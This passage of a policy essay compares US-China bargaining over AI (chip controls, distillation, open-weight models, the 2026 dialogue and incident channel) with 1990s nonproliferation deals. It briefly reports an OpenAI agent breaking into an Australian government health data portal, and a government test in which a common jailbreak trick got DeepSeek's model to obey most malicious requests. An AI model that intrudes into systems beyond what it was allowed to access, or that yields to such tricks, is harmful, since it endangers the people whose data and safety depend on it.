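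But in the 1990s the United States was mainly trying to stop China from selling certain goods to other countries. Most American policy on AI is about what China itself can get, which puts China closer to where Pakistan was then, as a destination that worries suppliers. What China passes on to others matters mainly when Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download.

### The chip controls

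The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. The controls have grown unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

The latest change came on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that could not import American chips had been renting time on them at data centres in countries such as Malaysia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply large amounts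 of computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, unless the recipient is an American company.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

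Chinese companies clearly still want American chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia's advanced chips to China, which would not be worth the trouble if Chinese companies had a good domestic substitute.

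China's demand for American chips may not last. Horowitz, a political scientist, and Kahn, a security analyst, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that export controls give the excluded country a strong reason to develop its own version, and that they give the leading country some time but cannot stop a technology from spreading. Huawei is already trying to catch up with Nvidia, and more efficient methods let companies get more from the chips they have. A Reuters investigation, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), found that Chinese developers were also making up for scarce chips by training their models on the output of American models.

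A bargain is possible even if China has substitutes for American chips. In 1997, China had other suppliers of reactors but still accepted the American terms for the sake of a successful summit. Because of the substitutes, though, access to American chips is probably worth more to China now than it will be in five years.

### What is left to offer or threaten

Washington had sanctions in force during the missile disputes too, and in 1992 and 1994 it lifted them in exchange for Chinese promises. This worked because American officials had told China what it had to do to get the sanctions lifted.

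The chip controls come with no such condition. The Commerce Department's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), names no change in Chinese conduct that would end the restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The rule's stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The department cites security risks, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule does not target all Chinese computing, since it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. But even if China adopted every safety measure American officials could think of, the department's reasons would still apply as long as Chinese companies were training advanced models.

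Lifting the chip controls would also be a stranger reward than selling reactors was. China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, so American reactors were not going to help it get one, and American companies hoped to profit from the sales. Selling chips in return for a safety promise would help Chinese laboratories train more powerful models, which the controls are meant to prevent. An American president would have to believe that the promise was worth more than America's lead in AI.

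A smaller offer is more realistic. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing badly needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). If she is right, Washington can offer to hold off on new controls without lifting existing ones. Trump has hinted that his administration already holds back in this way. When reporters asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, he suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

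The United States also has some threats left. Bills in the Senate would make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, and would let Congress review licences for advanced chips. In July 2026 Washington threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of copying American models. American officials could in principle attach a demand about safety to each of these threats. So far, they have mostly tightened controls without asking China for anything in return, and they can't threaten to impose a restriction that is already in force.

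A recent agreement on another subject shows that the old kind of bargain is still possible. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that in the trade truce of October 2025, Trump agreed to lower tariffs if China cracked down on fentanyl precursors (the chemicals used to make it), resumed buying soybeans and paused its controls on rare earths. The fentanyl part is fairly close to the 1997 nuclear bargain, since China was to stop its companies supplying particular goods in return for a particular economic benefit. But China also paused export controls of its own, a bargaining tool it hardly had in the 1990s.

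American officials could also offer technical help with safety. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with China and the Soviet Union on nuclear safety, and found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. He sees a similar problem in AI, where it is hard to separate data that would help another country monitor a model's safety from data that would help it build a better model.

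### China's counter-leverage

When the United States penalised China over missiles, China could refuse to talk or let its companies go on helping Pakistan, but it could do little to the American economy. That changed in April 2025, when China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals that carmakers and chipmakers depend on. Ganglani reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. China widened the controls considerably that October, then suspended some of them under the truce.

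China adopted export licences and control lists in the 1990s partly because the United States pressed it to. In 2024 it used the same methods against the United States, banning exports of dual-use gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers and ordering stricter checks on the users of graphite.

The recent suspensions have been short. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls by only two months, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). A week later the US Commerce Department issued the chip rule. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

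China didn't immediately use its minerals to retaliate. On 24 November it suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, but kept the ban on sales to American military users. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The short suspension also preserved the threat, because China can let a two-month waiver lapse without announcing a new penalty.

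This makes pressure over AI safety much riskier for Washington than pressure over the ring magnets was. In 1996 pressure put Boeing's and Westinghouse's contracts at risk, while today it could cut off materials that American factories need. The two governments may also use up their bargaining power on each other's export controls, leaving little for safety.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, uses three conditions from the political scientist William Norris to explain why American economic pressure has had so little effect on China. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay concludes that recent tariffs and export controls met none of them.

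That is too sweeping for advanced chips, which China has struggled to replace. The essay makes a stronger point about the size of the demand. China has treated self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing as a national goal since 2020, and it would not accept permanent American dominance to get some chips back. A promise to test the most dangerous models before release would be a much smaller demand.

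### The Geneva talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. The Economist reported this in May 2026 in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks.

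The article gives no Chinese version of the meeting, and American officials had a reason to blame the other side for a fruitless one, so the details deserve some caution. But the account fits how China has behaved elsewhere. It broke off climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in the 1990s it brought Taiwan into talks about missiles.

If the report is right, China was asking for a very large concession before the talks had begun. In 1997, by contrast, China had changed its conduct first, over more than a year, and the nuclear cooperation agreement took effect afterwards. No American official in Geneva could have given up the chip controls in return for a conversation about safety. The demand may have been an opening bid, or China may have had little interest in the subject and chosen a condition it knew the Americans would reject.

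China's later conduct suggests the condition was not absolute. In November 2024, with the controls still in place, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI with the United States. It asked for equality and mutual benefit but did not make lifting the chip controls a condition. Trump said he and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that AI should have "minimum guardrails", though they did not define them.

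Both governments gave up little by making these commitments, though, since neither is known to have wanted to let a computer launch its missiles. The Geneva condition could easily return if American officials asked for something that would slow Chinese companies down.

China has a reason to link AI safety to chip controls besides gaining an advantage in the talks. According to The Economist, some in China suspect that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how the technology develops, and that requests to share safety data are a way to obtain Chinese secrets. The chip controls make this suspicion hard to dispel, because few governments would readily take safety advice from a rival openly trying to limit their computing power. American officials are suspicious too. Ryan Fedasiuk, who served in the Biden administration, thinks China voices concern about AI safety mainly "to make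 the Americans look bad".

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger model. A company can use it to copy some of a rival's abilities without paying for all the research and computing that went into them.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and had hidden the source by going through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The agencies wrote that this was "likely with Chinese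 government awareness".

China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a "computing power monopoly", and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies.

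Much of this resembles the ring magnet dispute. In 1996 China argued that magnets were not on any list it had accepted, and now it says that the accusations have no legal basis. It has a point, since no international agreement forbids distillation and the American agencies themselves call it a "legitimate and useful technique". They object to the scale of the copying, the methods used to conceal it and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. As in 1996, it also matters what the Chinese government knew, and the agencies' "likely" leaves about as much room for argument as "wilfully" did then.

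But the two demands are different. When Washington objected to the magnets, it was worried about Pakistan's bomb and had no magnet business of its own to protect. The distillation advisory warns of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". American officials could make a safety argument against distillation, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. For China to take that argument seriously, they will have to separate it from the complaint that Chinese companies are catching up too cheaply.

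A Chinese promise to stop would also be hard to verify. Satellites can't detect distillation, and the best evidence is in the records of the American companies whose models receive the requests. Those companies compete with the firms they would be accusing. The Chinese government could probably make six well-known firms cut back if it wanted to, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the firms had stopped or had just found better intermediaries.

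### Releasing a model and selling a reactor

Most Chinese AI models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights. American officials see such models as a particular risk because they give anyone access to powerful tools. This part of the AI dispute most resembles the old one over exports, since the worry is what others might do with something China supplies.

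| | Reactor or missile sale in the 1990s | Release of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One known buyer | Anyone with an internet connection |
| When outsiders find out | Often years later, through intelligence | Immediately |
| When the seller's government can stop it | At any time before delivery, often over several years | Only before publication |
| What it can do afterwards | Withhold parts, fuel and technicians | Almost nothing |
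| Main use | Narrow, and sometimes plainly military | Mostly ordinary business |

A violation would in one way be easier to see than a missile sale. American analysts argued for years about whether crates in Pakistan held M-11 missiles, but a company that publishes a model wants everyone to know. It is harder to see what the company did before publishing, such as whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities and what it found. Nobody can track most of what users do with the model afterward, because they can run it privately on their own machines.

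When Washington complained in 1998 about a planned sale of Chinese chemicals to Iran, China could still stop the sale. A complaint about a published AI model would come too late, because copies would already be on computers around the world. Any useful rule would have to apply before release, and the United States would have to trust China to enforce it.

The Chinese government could probably restrain its AI companies, but it would need a reason to. The China Focus essay estimates that about two dozen organisations in the US and China do all frontier AI work, and points out that officials can summon their chief executives by name. These organisations are much easier to supervise than China's private chemical exporters.

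China has commercial reasons to keep publishing its best models. Free models attract users and developers, and Chinese laboratories also sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The commerce ministry presents China's open models as something companies everywhere can use, including American companies. Publishing also gives Chinese companies one of their main advantages over American rivals that keep their weights secret. If Washington asked China to stop, Beijing would assume that the purpose was to remove that advantage, and it might be partly right.

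China could also easily answer an American request by pointing to American policy. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export control category for certain model weights, but Washington never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule abolished it. When American negotiators asked China to adopt the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list in 1997, the United States was already applying that list. Now it would be asking China to license exports of model weights, which the United States does not control under a dedicated category.

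A narrower request would have a better chance. The two governments could agree that companies should withhold the weights of any model that tests above a set level of danger. This rule would not affect most Chinese releases, and it would also apply to American companies. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Mythos, that was too good at finding weaknesses in computer defences to release publicly. China's state media were sceptical at first but came to acknowledge the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities".

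The two sides would still have to agree on the tests. One idea in the Economist article is for both countries to use the same measures of dangerous behaviour, with each keeping its own results private. This would protect company secrets, but each government would then have to take the other's word about what it had found. "Dangerous capability" could also be as hard to define as "assistance" was in China's nuclear promise of 1996.

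### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Some specialists think nuclear history is a bad guide to AI. Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons. AI has uses in almost every part of the economy, while the most politically important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Making a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which a small group of suppliers can withhold, and AI has no comparable ingredient. And a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere.

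Supporters of the analogy usually answer that advanced chips could be controlled much as uranium is, because only a few companies in a few countries design and make them, and inspectors can physically count them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found this idea behind several of the proposals. Baker, one of the writers she covers, thinks checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips. But even supporters admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to publishing a trained model's weights.

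The evidence since 2022 partly supports each side. Four years after the first controls, Washington was still closing routes by which Chinese companies got American chips, so the cartel leaks, as Horowitz and Kahn expected. But those companies were still looking for such routes, so the chips have stayed scarce enough to matter. Horowitz and Kahn's June 2025 remark that AI is "not a weapon at all" is less convincing now, because Anthropic withheld Mythos ten months later.

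Their point about degrees may be the most serious one for anyone hoping to bargain with China. The MTCR's founders had a particular missile and warhead weight in mind when they set their limits, yet the United States and China still argued for years over the M-11. A limit on AI models would have no such natural threshold. A limit set by computing power would go out of date as companies learned to do more with less computing power.

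Hatz thinks critics of the analogy between nuclear technology and AI expect too much of it. She says writers often use nuclear history to find terms for a problem or to learn what failed, and neither use requires the two technologies to be alike. One failure she discusses is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that a country that is behind will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in the leader's advantage.

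China made much the same objection to the NPT in 1968, but it could later drop the objection without giving up much because the treaty let it keep its nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that froze each country's position as of late 2026 would leave China behind the United States. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an expert on nuclear arms negotiations, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The memory of the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century adds to their fear of being locked into second place.

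## Whether reputation and learning would move China on AI

China joined the NPT partly out of concern for its reputation, because well over a hundred countries had already joined, few holdouts remained, and China wanted to restore normal relations after the Tiananmen killings. None of these conditions applies to AI in 2026. No AI treaty has nearly as many members, so China wouldn't stand out by refusing to join one.

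The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It deals mainly with human rights and democracy and excludes national defence. Its first signatories were mostly European, along with the United States and Israel, so China loses no standing with countries such as Egypt or Indonesia by ignoring it.

China is also not trying to end a period of isolation. Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, the last time in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

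### China's own proposals

China now seeks a different kind of standing, as a country that writes the rules. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, that AI must stay under human control, and that the United Nations should discuss an international body to govern AI.

In the initiative, China repeats its old complaint about supplier clubs, opposing "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. The complaint has some basis. When the United States convened an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, the ten founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China.

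Premier Li Qiang presented a longer action plan in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. The plan calls for shared methods of testing for risks, exchanges of information about threats, and help for poorer countries, but it sets no limit on what Chinese laboratories may build.

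China seems to have founded the organisation by September 2026. A foreign reporter assumed so in a question to the Foreign Ministry, recorded in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The reporter asked whether China's new AI dialogue with Washington, which was limited to safety and warnings, meant that China was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He said the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the Americans.

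An organisation that China founded won't pressure it the way the NPT's membership did. But writing the rules may make a government more willing to follow them. China accepted unwelcome inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had helped negotiate, but it read the MTCR's guidelines, which others had written, as narrowly as it could. A government that drafts the rules can also leave out whatever would hurt it.

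### The United States as the holdout

At present the United States is more reluctant than China to accept international rules on AI. China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control.

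China can gain standing by calling for AI rules at little risk, since the United States will probably block any that would bind both countries. China's earlier demand that the superpowers disarm first was just as safe until they began to disarm. Nobody will know how serious China is about its AI proposals until an American government offers to accept a limit that applies to both.

Developing countries, whose opinion mattered so much in China's decision to join the NPT, may not want China to restrain itself on AI. Many of them want cheap access to AI, which China's open-weight models offer. If China withheld its best models as too dangerous, some of these governments would accuse it of siding with the rich countries. Their view could change if someone used a Chinese model to do serious harm in one of those countries.

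### Chinese experts and Chinese laboratories

Learning in the 1990s depended on regular contact with foreigners, evidence that the danger affected China, and experts who could reach decision-makers. China has far more experts to consult on AI than it had on arms control in the 1980s.

In February 2025 several leading institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network with no power to regulate, but some of the people in it are close to government. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, has served as a counsellor to the State Council. That April, Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities at a Politburo study session on AI.

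The concern also appears in documents meant mainly for Chinese officials and companies. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version covers the loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Few foreigners will read the framework, so it is better evidence of real worry than a speech at an international summit, although it is only guidance.

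Laboratories have gone less far. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross, and the laboratory tested Chinese and American models against it. The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, graded seven AI companies that same month and failed both of the Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu. (The best American company got only a C+.)

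In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. The department also runs the chip controls, so it had an interest in the result, but bias can hardly explain a gap that large.

Sceptics such as Ryan Fedasiuk, who thinks China raises AI safety mainly to embarrass Washington, can also point to the events of September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI and said this would need cooperation with China. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese leadership and its media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Later that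 month Xi proposed that the two countries guard together against the misuse of AI. China seemed to welcome safety as a subject for diplomacy but not as a reason to slow down. Trump was just as inconsistent, calling fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China and then agreeing to the talks.

China has also regulated AI at home, which purely performative concern wouldn't explain. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies responsible for what their public chatbots produce and require security assessments of those that could sway public opinion. The government accepted this burden on its companies because it saw a danger to itself, mostly from political content. Since it already believes AI can be dangerous, Chinese experts have to persuade it that a model that helps someone build a weapon or attack a power grid threatens the government too.

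### A Chinese ship and an American chatbot

The most direct evidence so far that AI could endanger China is a CNN report that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of false intelligence. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese blogger, retells the incident, which happened that spring during the conflict with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to process intelligence about the ship, and the resulting report wrongly said that it was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the military called off the boarding. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

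The story closely resembles the *Yinhe* affair, except that in 1993 the two governments argued for weeks before anyone searched the ship, while in 2026 an armed boarding could have happened before any such argument.

CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme, quotes Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, as saying that the United States and China agreed in principle in May on a channel for AI incidents. Huxiu's blogger suggests that the scare led to the September agreement on the channel, since CNN published its report on 18 September, the two sides met in New York on 20 September, and China released the agreement on 26 September. American officials may have had the near miss in mind by May, but CNN's report came too late to give China the idea.

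The same programme describes how an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. OpenAI didn't notice until August and told Australia on 10 September. A channel between governments would not have helped much, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received from the company. Stories like this may also lead Chinese officials to fear American AI more than their own.

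### The September agreement

Both governments published nearly identical terms from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The terms set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), schedules the next exchange "in November 2026", while the White House text has "by November 2026", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both texts call it the "next" exchange because officials had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.

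The two sides did not agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both would use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. When asked about this, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The name hardly matters, but the mismatch resembles the missile talks of 1991, when Washington also announced more than China would confirm.

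The incident channel has larger gaps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. Huxiu reported that the two sides disagreed about who decides what counts as a serious national security threat, and that China did not want Washington to decide alone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

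Accounts also differ on whether it exists yet. Rudd said in early October that he understood it was already running. But in November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, still described it as something he hoped to build with China, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Bessent led the American side, so his account is safer to rely on.

The dialogue may matter more than the channel, at least for learning. Even if its first meetings produced little, a regular dialogue on AI could create demand for experts, as the Geneva disarmament talks did in the 1980s. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created.

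### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". It adds that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

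Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a longer Chinese version, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". Neither version mentions guardrails or military decisions.

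Those two points come from American television interviews. Trump mentioned undefined "minimum guardrails" to NBC, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing this agreement in two ways, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".

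The difference matters because a rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule about major actions might cover only the order to start a war. Bessent also did not say what involvement means. An officer who approves a hundred computer-chosen targets in an hour is involved in some sense. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the summit.

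Xi may not have agreed to anything new. Since the 2023 initiative, China has been saying that AI must stay under human control, so an American listener could mistake a familiar Chinese phrase for a new commitment about weapons. China has also avoided more detailed commitments on the subject. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a blueprint for the responsible military use of AI, but China attended without endorsing it.

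It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as promised. The leaders certainly discussed AI, and Yonhap had taken "next exchange" to mean their meeting. But by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting of officials or published anything on model testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### From principles to rules

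The table places China's steps on AI on the same scale as its nonproliferation steps, from accepting a principle to writing domestic rules.

| Step on AI | Form | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Written by China | Accepting a principle |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Affirmed by Xi and Biden | Accepting a principle |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Founded by China | Joining an organisation, though one of its own making |
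| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Written in both governments' texts | Agreement to talk, with no limit on conduct |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Spoken by Trump | At most a principle |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken by Bessent | A principle, if China confirms it |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Published by a standards committee | Guidance, short of a domestic rule |
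| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Binding regulation | Domestic rule, mainly about content |

China joined the NPT five years before it had a public nuclear export regulation, but it already has binding AI rules even though there is no treaty for them to implement. Its government therefore has the laws and staff it lacked when the ring magnets went to Pakistan. However, the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not control what a Chinese company publishes for users abroad. To regulate that, China would need something closer to an export control.

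The agreement on nuclear weapons is firmer than anything from Shenzhen, because China's own account of the 2024 meeting includes it. The November remarks are more like Premier Zhao Ziyang's 1984 White House toast, which did not end China's help to Pakistan. Even the toast was better evidence of China's position, because a Chinese leader gave it on China's behalf, while the guardrails are known only from Trump.

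### Sharing safety without sharing capabilities

Scientists have kept up the kind of foreign contact through which China's first arms controllers learned about arms control. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The agreement binds no government, but some of the Chinese participants have influence with officials.

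Official exchanges are harder because, as Jeffrey Ding noted, safety knowledge is hard to separate from capabilities. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues worried that joint work might speed up dangerous research, expose secrets or give one side a chance to do harm. They thought shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements were the most suitable subjects. Engineers from both countries could, for example, study how to prove what a data centre had been used for without revealing the model trained there.

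Bessent's idea of exchanging methods for testing models is riskier. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous has to include expert questions and correct answers, which are worth stealing. Techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities may also make the model more useful to its owner. The two governments could avoid most of this risk by keeping the questions to themselves and comparing only procedures, such as when a company must test and who can stop a release, though they would then learn less about each other's models.

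American critics can object that even this much helps a competitor. Bessent himself told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. There is suspicion in China too, where state media and commentators claimed, according to Asia Times, that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. Exchanges of this kind are also easy to break off, as happened between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories in 1999.

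Even a successful exchange might not make China more cautious. American scientists once taught their Chinese colleagues about missile defence, and China used the knowledge to campaign against an American programme. If Chinese officials became convinced that a model like Anthropic's Mythos can break into protected computer systems, they could conclude that nobody should build such models without limits, or that China needs one of its own. Either conclusion would give China a reason to keep such a model's weights secret, but the second would also make it build faster.
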